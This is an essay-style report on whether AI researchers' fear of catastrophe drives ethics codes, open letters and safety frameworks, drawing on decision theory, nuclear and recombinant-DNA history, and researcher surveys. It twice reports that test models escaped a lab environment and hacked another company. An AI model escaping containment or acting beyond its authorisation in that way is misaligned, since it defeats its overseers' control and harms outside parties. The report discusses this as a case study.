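# Why AI researchers feel pressure to "do enough" about catastrophe, and what the resulting ethics initiatives change

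## The claim and the words it uses

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable AI models, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development as it becomes automated. In doing so, they asked for restraint on their own work.

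Letters like this one are one kind of ethics initiative among several. Since about 2016, AI companies, governments and professional societies have published principles, set up ethics teams and review procedures, and made public pledges. A common explanation is that researchers working on a technology that might kill a great many people dread seeing the disaster coming and doing nothing, and that this dread keeps producing new codes, new boards and new things to call ethical problems. The explanation is plausible, but it combines three claims that need different evidence.

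### Three claims

The claim that researchers feel pressure means that many of them fear a catastrophe and think they would share the blame if they stayed silent. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at ten per cent but regards preventing it as a job for governments is worried but not under this pressure. Surveys in which most researchers dismissed catastrophe would count against the claim, and so would interviews in which worried researchers held someone else responsible and seemed untroubled. Some prominent researchers do dismiss catastrophe. In the 2023 essay *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI*, Gardels set the regrets of Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had just left Google, beside the opinion of the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and several colleagues in Quebec. They thought extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and worried that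 talk of it distracted people from surveillance, disinformation and the loss of whole occupations.

The origin claim is that this pressure brings about the initiatives. This is harder to test, because a company might also publish principles in response to a scandal, a rival's principles or the prospect of regulation. The claim would be weaker if codes came mostly from legal and policy departments, or appeared after bad publicity whatever the staff believed. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a history of the field, Tollon and Vallor (2025) trace the companies' own documents to a desire, and sometimes a need, to regulate themselves. That explanation is compatible with pressure from anxious researchers but does not depend on it.

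The effect claim is that the initiatives change what developers do or what the law can hold them to. Even a pledge that nobody followed could have a legal effect, because a lawyer can quote it in court. Evidence against the claim would include developers who have read a code making the same decisions as those who haven't, companies dropping a procedure once it delays a product, and courts treating published promises as advertising. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) repeats the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 judgement that there was little evidence of ethics frameworks having meaningfully changed the design of AI systems. That judgement cannot settle the matter for later initiatives, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks codes work.

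Either of these claims can be true without the other. A company might set up a review board only to calm reporters, and the board might still block its products. Sincerely frightened researchers might write a letter that nobody acts on.

### Terms

In this report, a catastrophic outcome is harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. The term covers an AI system that helps a terrorist group start a pandemic and kill millions, but not a hiring tool that unjustly rejects women. An ethics initiative is any code, set of principles, board, review procedure, open letter or pledge intended to make AI development more responsible, such as the AI Principles Google published in 2018.

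An omission is a failure to act. An engineer who tells nobody about an alarming test result commits an omission, while one who falsifies the result commits a harmful act. Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm or face penalties for it, as when a court orders a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its product. Guilt and liability often occur separately. A researcher may lose sleep over an omission for which no court would award damages. A company may also owe damages for harm that troubled none of its employees.

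Problematisation is the process by which people come to treat something as a problem of a certain kind, which then calls for certain kinds of answer. The label "responsible AI" is a likely example. Tollon and Vallor point out that Google, Microsoft and Accenture all chose it when "AI ethics" was already available. They suggest this is because "ethics" raises open questions about justice and the good life, whereas people can take "responsible" to mean following the right process with the right tools, such as checklists, impact assessments and fairness benchmarks. If so, choosing that word also determined what sort of expert the companies would hire.

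Ethics work can also be reactive or proactive, a distinction that Ienca, Kressig and colleagues (2017) drew for devices such as brain–computer headsets in *Proactive Ethical Design for Neuroengineering, Assistive and Rehabilitation Technologies*. Reactive ethics deals with conflicts as they arise, usually once the product is finished, as when ethicists examined headsets already on sale and argued that their security flaws threatened users' privacy. Proactive ethics tries to prevent the conflict, as when engineers designed a system to put privacy safeguards into the headset itself. Reactive work can address a concrete problem, while proactive work has to guess at the future. But reactive work comes when there is little room left to change the device, and it tends to set ethicists up as judges of the engineers. The July 2026 letter has a reactive side too. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees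 at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that two test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard statement of the trade-off between acting early and acting late. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

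*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains each half. Harms become visible only after companies have built the technology into products and sold them widely, and people have rearranged their lives around them. By then, these companies and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are, so they resist controls. This is hard on a researcher who fears a guilty omission, because there is little evidence to support an early warning, and by the time there is proof it may be too late to stop the technology.

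People have managed to control some technologies, which would be hopeless if the dilemma held strictly. Regulators cleaned up car exhausts, though late, because they understood the pollutants even as engines changed. Nuclear power and civil aviation are too complicated for anyone to trace every path to failure in advance, yet engineers kept accidents rare by building in several layers of protection. The article is more pessimistic about technologies such as artificial intelligence, where one name covers very different things and general-purpose capabilities do harm or good depending on who uses them.

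Collingridge also proposed ways to respond to the dilemma, although Genus and Stirling find that later writers cite it far more than they engage with the rest of his argument. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with a handful of companies training very large models in very large data centres, looks much like the arrangement he advised against.

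### The physicists and the biologists

AI researchers often compare their position to that of the scientists who built the atomic bomb. The film director Christopher Nolan said in 2023 that some AI researchers had told him they were having an "Oppenheimer moment", after J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

The physicists' fears changed as the war went on. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, fearing a German bomb, wrote to President Roosevelt and urged him to build one first. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that scientists on the resulting Manhattan Project worried about the destructive power of their work almost from the outset but had no authority to limit its use. The German effort stopped in 1944, which removed the original reason for the race, but work at Los Alamos went on. According to the mathematician Y Cooper, in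 Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project. Rotblat later explained why the others stayed, saying that you "forget that you are a human being", carry on for the sake of the gadget, and find the justification afterwards.

Rotblat went back to physics and worked on medical uses of radiation. In 1957 he co-founded the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear technology, and in 1995 he and his colleagues received the Nobel Peace Prize for that work. Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb, argued for international control of nuclear weapons, and lost his security clearance. Most of this came after August 1945, when governments already had the weapon. Rotblat's resignation may have settled his conscience, but it didn't stop the others from finishing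 the bomb.

The biologists acted much earlier. Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different species, and in the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus linked to tumours, to bacterial DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes what followed. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that laboratory workers might be at risk if such molecules got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that Pollack was wrong, and held off. In 1973 another group put an antibiotic-resistance gene into *E. coli*, and in July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they had assessed the hazards. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial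 Fate*, the moratorium covered putting resistance genes into bacteria that lacked them and joining animal-virus genes to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to lift the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They concluded, despite some loud dissent, that most of the work should resume. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended matching containment to the estimated risk, starting strict and relaxing as knowledge improved. Minimal-risk work required lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while high-risk work required airlocks, negative air pressure, and showers on the way out. The participants deferred a few experiments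 altogether, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar conditions that were binding on its grant holders. Legislators proposed various laws, but none passed.

People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can restrain themselves, and up to a point it is. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) counted hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and accepted that the colleagues who had seen no danger were right. But the good outcome does not show that the precautions caused it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open the possibility that the risk assessment was closer to a ritual and everybody was lucky.

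Asilomar is also a clear case of problematisation. The organisers defined the problem as dangerous organisms escaping from laboratories, so the answers were airlocks and weakened bacteria. Critics complained that the meeting ignored biological warfare, genetic screening and gene therapy. Berg replied that those lay far in the future and that the meeting had to deal with the risk the scientists had themselves raised. He also said openly that the participants wanted the science to go forward and did not want to leave the rules to others. So even here, where the fear was real and the scientists gave something up by holding back, fear was only part of the cause.

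The biologists also had a means of enforcement that AI researchers lack. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold the money, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI. Berg, thinking of stem cells and modified crops, doubted that the Asilomar model would work again where economic self-interest and entrenched moral conflict were strong.

### Two waves of AI initiatives

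AI's own ethics initiatives fall into two periods, and the common account, that fear of catastrophe drove them, is much more plausible for the second. Tollon and Vallor connect the attention to AI ethics from 2016 to 2020 with incidents in recruiting, facial recognition, criminal sentencing and voter profiling, which harmed particular people and had little to do with extinction. Most company principles from those years concern fairness, privacy and transparency, though OpenAI's Charter is an exception because it addresses AI that might harm humanity. The second period began in 2023, but some companies also cut back their ethics work that year, when Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team and Meta moved most of its responsible-AI staff into product work.

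From 2016 to 2020:

- 2016: Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Facebook form the Partnership on AI to develop best practices.
- 2017: DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, opens an Ethics & Society research unit.
- 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter and Google its AI Principles.
- 2019: The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopts a recommendation on AI, and an expert group presents the European Commission with its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. More than 80 sets of guidelines are now public.

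From 2023 to 2026:

- 2023: In May, Hinton leaves Google, and leading AI scientists and executives sign a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their first safety frameworks, policies on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- 2024: At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks of this kind.
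- 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, which called for AI to be safe, ethical and trustworthy.
- 2026: Employees of the frontier companies publish their July letter, in which, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, they ask for the ability to brake and stop short of asking anyone to use it.

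## Theories of why worry produces codes and boards

A frightened researcher could resign, change fields or say nothing, and her employer could ignore her. Scholars offer at least five explanations of why so many codes, principles, boards and letters appear instead, and only some of them require anyone to be frightened. Several could be true at once, but they imply different patterns in who launches initiatives and when, so evidence could count against any one of them.

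### Regret over an omission

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to speak up about a danger. Speaking up will do her 1 unit of harm, counting the time, the awkwardness and the damage to her career. The catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. She thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is coming, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that speaking up would avert it. The expected benefit of speaking up is 1,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 0.01 units, which is a hundredth of the harm to her. If she weighs outcomes by their probability, she will stay quiet.

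She might instead try to avoid whatever she would most regret. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret, and the usual source for it is Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). The regret of an act, as *Is Minimax Regret Applicable to Voting Decisions?* defines it, is the gap between what the act brings and the best she could have got had she known in advance how the world would turn out. Her regrets look like this:

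| What she does | Regret if her act would change nothing | Regret if her act would avert the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks up | 1 | 0 |
| Stays quiet | 0 | 999 |

The worst regret from speaking up is 1 and the worst from staying quiet is 999, so under this rule she speaks up. She would do the same if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, because the table doesn't include the odds.

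Political scientists first used the rule to explain voting. One vote almost never decides a national election, so the expected gain from voting is smaller than the time and effort it takes, yet millions of people vote. Ferejohn and Fiorina (1974), in *The Paradox of Not Voting*, showed that someone who minimises her worst regret will vote under quite general conditions.

Under this rule, she never reaches a point where she has done enough. After she signs a letter, she can still join a review board, and in some possible world the letter fails and the board succeeds. Her worst regret is again 1 if she joins and 999 if she doesn't, and the same holds for whatever comes next. Planning everything in advance doesn't help. Suppose she could do ten things, each with a loss of 1, and any one of them might be the only one that works. Her worst regret is 999 if she does none of them and 10 if she does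 all ten. If she does nine, it is 1,008, because all nine might be useless when the tenth would have prevented the disaster. So by this rule doing nine is worse than doing nothing, and she has to do all ten. With a thousand possible acts, the loss from doing everything would equal the loss from the catastrophe itself, and the rule would favor doing nothing. Someone who weighs probabilities can at least stop when the next act is no longer worth doing.

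Bonanno, in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, considers people who learn how things turned out but not what would have happened otherwise. The researcher is in the same position, because she will never find out whether she could have stopped a catastrophe that came after she stayed quiet, or whether her letter helped prevent one that didn't come.

The rule is poor advice. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that under it, everyone who wants to be president would vote and write in their own name. Beck (1975), in *The Paradox of Minimax Regret*, objected that it assumes people know nothing about the probabilities, when voters know something about them. AI researchers do too, and many will put a number on the risk. The two political scientists replied that such criticisms missed the point, because their aim was to describe how people decide, not to recommend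 it. That defence also applies to frightened researchers. But the result also depends on which worlds the researcher thinks of. If we add a third column in which her letter itself brings on a disaster, perhaps by handing the lead to a more careless developer, her worst regret from speaking up becomes 1,001, and the same rule leads her to stay quiet.

If regret is the cause, a researcher's readiness to sign and volunteer should depend on whether she thinks catastrophe is possible at all, and hardly on whether she puts the probability at 1 or 30 per cent. A steep rise in readiness with the estimated probability would suggest that researchers are weighing outcomes by their likelihood in the ordinary way. Ordinary weighing can also lead people to act on small chances. At the odds in the example, speaking up becomes worthwhile once the harm from catastrophe is set at 100,000 instead of 1,000,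 and a researcher who cares about millions of deaths could easily reach a figure like that. Acting on a small chance is therefore not in itself evidence of regret.

### Many hands

Regret might explain why one person acts, but thousands of people work on AI, and each can leave it to others to act. Blame is also hard to place. Alpsancar (2023) notes in *What is AI Ethics?* that developers in many countries each build a part, and that customers can use the same scoring program for advertising, loans or hiring. It is often unclear which decision led to which harm. This is the problem of many hands, and one would expect it to make people do less.

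The simplest model of this is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, introduced. Each of N people can pay a cost c to secure a benefit b for the whole group. One volunteer is enough, and if nobody volunteers, everybody gets nothing. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. Someone who waits gets b, unless all the other N − 1 people wait too. In the equilibrium where everybody follows the same strategy, the two options must be equally good, and solving for the probability that each person acts gives

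p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 10, each person acts with a probability of 90 per cent in a group of two and about 23 per cent in a group of ten. The chance that nobody acts rises from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. The expected number of volunteers rises only from 1.8 to 2.3, and is still 2.3 in a group of ten thousand.

So the basic model cannot account for the more than 1,100 signatures on one letter. One reason is that a letter needs many signatures to carry any weight, whereas Diekmann's game needs only one volunteer. But people also volunteer more than the model implies when they play Diekmann's exact game. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker 2018), 648 people played it once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. The benefit was 10 euros and volunteering cost 5 or 8. Around 20 per cent volunteered in the groups of about 100, where the model predicts fewer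 than 1 per cent. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, though there was only one group for each cost at the two largest sizes. The groups of three did worst. A third of them had no volunteer when the cost was 5 euros, and more than half had none when it was 8.

In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), each person volunteered less often in larger groups, which fits part of the formula's prediction. But Kopányi-Peuker reports that in this experiment too, larger groups were more likely to end up with a volunteer.

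One reason for the surplus is that some people want to be the one who helps. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) describes an experiment in which everyone in a group received a $10 bonus except one member, and the others could offer to give up a little so that this person got most of a bonus too. The experimenters counted subjects who volunteered at the first possible instant as "let-me-do-it" types, who would rather do the good deed themselves than see someone else do it. When helping cost $1, these types made up 22 per cent of subjects if the helper stayed anonymous and 36 per cent if the experimenters announced the helper's name to the room. When it cost $4, the shares were 15 and 19 per cent, so recognition mattered much more when helping was cheap. With recognition, the share of subjects who would not help, even when nobody else could, rose from 17 per cent at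 $1 to 42 per cent at $4.

The desire to act personally, even when others already have, explains fairly well how too little action and too many initiatives could occur together. Signing an open letter takes little effort and is visible to everyone. Delaying a product because of an unproven fear is expensive, and few people outside the company will ever hear of it. People with this desire therefore keep adding letters, pledges and committees, while there may still be nobody willing to delay a product.

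Some acts also become easier when others join in. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the burden on each volunteer falls steeply as others join, and if it is low enough to begin with, a large group is more likely to act than a small one. Whistleblowing is one example, since managers cannot easily punish everybody. Similarly, the nine-hundredth person to sign a letter runs less risk than the first. Talking beforehand also helps, and Diekmann thought the question of what was rational had a definitive answer only for players who could do so.

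Participants in these experiments had only a few dollars or euros at stake, and none risked a job. The percentages therefore don't transfer to AI companies, but the pattern could. If it does, worried researchers should often take visible actions that require little sacrifice and rarely take those that require a lot. These larger sacrifices should also be rarer per person in large companies than in small ones. If researchers refused work or resigned about as readily as they signed letters, that would be evidence against this explanation.

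### Copying other organisations

An organisation can set up an ethics board even if nobody in it is worried. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because the people they depend on expect a proper organisation to have them, whether or not the structures help with the work. When a structure would get in the way, managers keep it separate from the work, a practice called decoupling. This doesn't require dishonesty, since an ethics team can be sincere even if the engineers never consult it.

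In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field end up so alike. Governments and other powerful bodies impose the same demands on them, organisations that are unsure what to do copy ones that look successful, and professionals with the same training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. AI companies around 2018 had good reason to be unsure what to do about ethics, and most of the field's guidelines appeared within a few years of one another.

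The guidelines of companies, professional bodies and governments also share a handful of principles, among them fairness, transparency, privacy and avoiding harm. Alpsancar traces this approach to medical ethics, where philosophers drew up short lists of principles in the late 1970s in response to abuses in research on patients. Brent Mittelstadt, whose argument she follows, thinks the lists work in medicine because doctors share an aim and a professional identity, and because regulators back the principles up. Software developers have no common profession and, in most places, little regulation backed their principles. If he is right, AI companies adopted the list without the conditions that made it work in medicine, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan described.

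Some of the copying was done openly. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (van Maanen, 2022) describes how Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who thought there were already too many lists of principles, made another by merging what six of them had in common and adding a principle they thought was missing. They say their list influenced the OECD's recommendation on AI.

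Similarity alone is weak evidence that codes were copied, because people who think carefully about the same technology may reach the same conclusions. Some ethicists see the similarity as a sign that the field is gradually working out what good practice is. Shared gaps are better evidence of copying than shared principles. One study of prominent AI codes, which Alpsancar discusses, found that they were all written on the assumption that AI would arrive and covered only how to build it well. One might expect careful people working separately to have sometimes raised the option of not building something.

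People can adopt a way of talking without doing anything differently, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called generic performativity, or the talk can change what they do, which he called effective performativity. Using this distinction in *Expectations of artificial intelligence and the performativity of ethics*, Kerr, Barry and Kelleher (2020) put the discussion of "ethical AI" in the generic category. A code that does take effect can still drift from its purpose. Jacob Metcalf, whom van Maanen quotes, warned that the system for running a code may come to demand more attention than the commitments that led people to write it.

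If copying is the main cause, initiatives should spread through industry bodies, consultancies and summits, and companies with few worried staff should adopt them about as fast as companies with many. Later documents should resemble earlier ones, even when the companies' products are quite different. The theory would be weakened if codes addressed the dangers of each company's own products and appeared first at the companies whose researchers worried most.

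### Ethics washing

On a less charitable view, companies adopt ethics initiatives because they are afraid of regulators. This idea comes from environmental politics, where the biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry. *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022) collects the corresponding terms for AI. Ben Wagner wrote in 2018 that ethics was becoming the new "industry self-regulation", an easier choice for governments unable or unwilling to make rules. In 2019 Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had served on the European Commission's expert group, accused industry of organising ethical debates to distract the public and delay effective regulation.

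The accusation covers several kinds of conduct, which Floridi distinguished in 2019. In what he called ethics shopping, a company chooses principles that fit what it already does, so that its code justifies its existing behaviour. A company can also exaggerate how ethical its products are. Or it can use its code as an argument against a law, which Floridi called ethics lobbying and which was the kind of conduct Metzinger alleged. Ethics lobbying matters most for the question of what the initiatives change, because here a code does have an effect, but a harmful one.

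None of this requires researchers to be frightened, though frightened researchers may be useful to a company that wants to look concerned. It does require intent. Seele and Schultz define machinewashing, their term for the AI version, as a strategy of misleading people about ethical AI. A company that sincerely publishes principles and then fails to follow them has decoupled its policy from its practice, but that isn't machinewashing. The two look the same from outside, and companies' stated motives aren't much help in telling them apart, since a sincere company and a cynical one would state the same ones.

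The label "ethics washing" is easy to misuse. If a company without a code is irresponsible and a company with one is washing, nothing a company does can count in its favour. Elettra Bietti used "ethics bashing" for the further step from criticising how companies use ethics to dismissing ethical work altogether. That would be unfair to an employee who spends years getting a review procedure to work inside a reluctant company. It would also misread the evidence, because Seele and Schultz quote one definition under which greenwashing requires both a misleading message and an outside accuser, so the number of accusations depends as much on the critics as on the companies.

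Van Maanen accepts Bietti's distinction but thinks it excuses ethicists too easily. Abstract principles are easy to abuse, and in his view people who publish lists of them share responsibility for what companies do with the lists. He would prefer ethicists to work from detailed cases. His model is a US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s, whose members usually agreed on particular cases and disagreed only about the moral theory behind their answers. A company would find it harder to misuse a detailed judgement about one product than a promise to respect human dignity, although it could presumably choose cases that suit it, just as it can with principles.

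If this theory is right, companies should announce codes and boards when legislators are preparing bills, let them lapse when the threat of legislation fades, and lobby against laws that would make their own promises binding. The theory could not easily explain a company that kept an expensive procedure going with no law in prospect, or asked for its voluntary commitments to become law. It would take many such companies, not just one, to refute the theory for the rest of the industry.

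### Naming a new kind of problem

The last explanation, problematisation, concerns what happens after people name a worry. Michel Foucault developed the idea in his later work and applied it to madness, crime and sexuality. The political scientist Carol Bacchi turned it into a way of reading policy. She starts from what a document proposes and works back to what the problem must be for the proposal to make sense. A fairness checklist makes sense if the problem is a flawed product, but less sense if the problem is the decision to build it. Once people accept a description of the problem, they need experts, meetings and documents to deal with it, and the experts then have reason to find more of it.

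Kerr and colleagues traced a similar process in 41 British, Irish and European documents published since 2011. Whistle-blowers such as Edward Snowden exposed what governments and companies were already doing with people's data, while Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, none of them a specialist in AI, warned about superintelligent machines. Ethics became a concern in the policy documents from 2016. The Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, set up a data ethics group and an ethics advisory group, and the Ada Lovelace Institute received £5 million over five years to study the ethical issues. The Turing Institute itself received about £90 million of public money. The concern with ethics did bring new posts and institutions, but they were a small addition to a much larger investment in building the technology. This sequence doesn't prove that the warnings caused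 the new bodies, since both might have followed from AI's commercial success.

The term "existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something close to it, has a similar history. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how the 2023 extinction statement spread. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament that September. A year later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people to warn of such risks, was chairing a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement, helped to draft a bill that would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. The governor rejected it, so naming a problem can evidently lead to a bill without producing a law.

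Bareis and colleagues regard much of this as a distraction. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims with weak support, many comparisons between machines and human minds, and little about infrastructure or the power of large companies. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people face now. Their criticism of the journals may well be fair, but they searched in September 2024 and left out blogs, books and commentaries, where they acknowledge most of the debate takes place. Some of what sounded speculative then has since happened on a small scale, as when OpenAI's test models escaped in July 2026.

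If naming matters as much as this theory implies, a new label should attract ethicists and institutions even where the harm is small, and large harms without a new label should attract too few. Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, counts 938 works on the ethics of self-driving vehicles published since 2010. Ordinary traffic kills more than a million people a year but gets much less attention from ethicists. This fits the theory, but it also fits the explanation that ethicists write about unsettled questions, and everyone already agrees that road deaths are bad.

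Bracanović goes further and argues that many AI concerns are not really moral problems, or not new ones. He blames habits of mind that were useful to our ancestors. People see agents where there are none, because mistaking a shadow for an intruder is less dangerous than mistaking an intruder for a shadow. They also treat upsetting things as wrong and pass on bad news. He thinks ethicists are just as prone to these habits, and that their profession rewards them for giving in to them. One of his examples is blackmail with deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings that look real. AI makes it easier, but everyone already knew that blackmail was wrong. He has a point here, and it matters because problematisation affects who handles the case. The police deal with extortion, but the same act framed as an AI ethics problem may go to a panel that writes guidelines.

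The general claim is much weaker than the example. Bracanović acknowledges that he has no direct data on AI ethicists. He relies partly on publication counts, and in March 2026 he found 3,268 publications containing phrases such as "AI ethics", against 2,823 for "animal rights" and 423 for "world hunger". But scholars who study hunger may prefer terms such as "food insecurity", and one would expect many papers on AI ethics because AI entered so many people's lives as the literature grew. He also remarks that nobody carried out the six-month pause that an open letter demanded in 2023, and that the predicted disasters did not follow. But someone who feared a 1 in 100 chance of disaster would also have thought it 99% likely that none would follow.

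His evolutionary argument can also support the other side. Our ancestors benefited from false alarms because missing a predator was far worse than running from nothing. If missing an AI catastrophe would also be far worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, then jumpiness is sensible here too. The argument then depends on the size of the risk and the burden of the precaution, and our evolutionary history can't settle either.

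The best-supported part of the critique is about careers. Königs (2025) argues in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* that the way the discipline is organised pushes ethicists to portray AI critically. In large research projects, for instance, the ethicist's role is often to find risks, and one who finds none has little to publish and poor career prospects. This is a good reason to discount the number of problems that academic ethicists announce, but it applies much less well to the researchers who build the systems. Some signatories of the July 2026 letter may have safety in their job titles, but they work for companies that make money by developing AI, and many of them would presumably have done better by keeping quiet.

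## Surveys of what AI researchers worry about

The two largest surveys of AI researchers give different impressions of how many fear a catastrophe, mostly because they asked different questions. A team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers for their single greatest worry, and about 3 per cent named existential risk. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked thousands how likely human extinction or something equally bad was, and half put it at 5 per cent or more.

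### The single greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by a UCL team. The team listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a public archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, in June and July 2024. The questionnaire was started by 7,595 people and finished by 5,318. The team analysed 4,260 of these responses, 77 per cent of them from people in universities or research organisations.

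Most respondents were positive about AI. About 87 per cent, or 3,700 people, thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9 per cent, fewer than 400, thought the risks were greater. In an official survey of the British public, the shares were 57 and 28 per cent. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that the 87 per cent was made up of 54 per cent of respondents who saw more benefits and 33 per cent, about 1,400 people, who thought the benefits and risks roughly equal.

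The team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers read these by hand and sorted them into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer. Some of the results were:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% | 368 |
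| Misinformation | 8.8% | 327 |
| Lost jobs | 7.1% | 264 |
| Hype | 5.1% | 190 |
| Alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Nothing | 1.4% | 52 |

Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of academics and people in industry named existential risk. She did most of the coding and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

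The 3 per cent figure depends on how the team divided the categories. It had separate ones for people losing their agency to AI (37 answers), superintelligent or sentient systems (74), and unspecified fears about safety (59). Adding these to the categories for existential risk and for alignment and control gives about 445 answers, or 12 per cent, which is more than malicious use received. That is an upper limit, because one answer could count in several categories and some of these answers had little to do with catastrophe. The malicious use category may also include fears of an engineered pandemic, though Karanam writes that few people specified the kind of misuse.

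Just over half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, was inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 per cent of the other respondents. But the group that thought AGI inevitable was also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. The people who said this were not necessarily the ones who named those worries, but expecting very powerful AI evidently doesn't make researchers as a group want to hold back.

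### A probability of extinction

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Each participant got one of three versions of a question about extinction (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The most general asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who got this version, the median answer was 5 per cent, and 47 per cent of people gave an answer of at least 10 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers.

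The second version asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median was 10 per cent, twice as high, even though this event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Different people answered each version, so no participant contradicted themselves. The doubling overstates the difference, because people answer in round numbers. The median jumps from 5 to 10 once more than half give at least 10, and that share was 47 per cent for the first version and 51 per cent for the second.

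AI Impacts ran the newest wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports that the survey invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, but the mean had risen only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 people gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

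These numbers are compatible with UCL's 3 per cent. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread lies and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it will end humanity can answer 5 per cent in the AI Impacts survey and "misinformation" in UCL's. AI Impacts' participants seem to have thought in much this way. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86 per cent calling for substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion with 79 per cent. In the 2024 wave, false information again came first with 83 per cent, while powerful AI with badly set goals and AI causing a catastrophe got 46 and 43 per cent. Both surveys therefore found that misinformation worries researchers most, and AI Impacts also found that many take a far worse possibility seriously.

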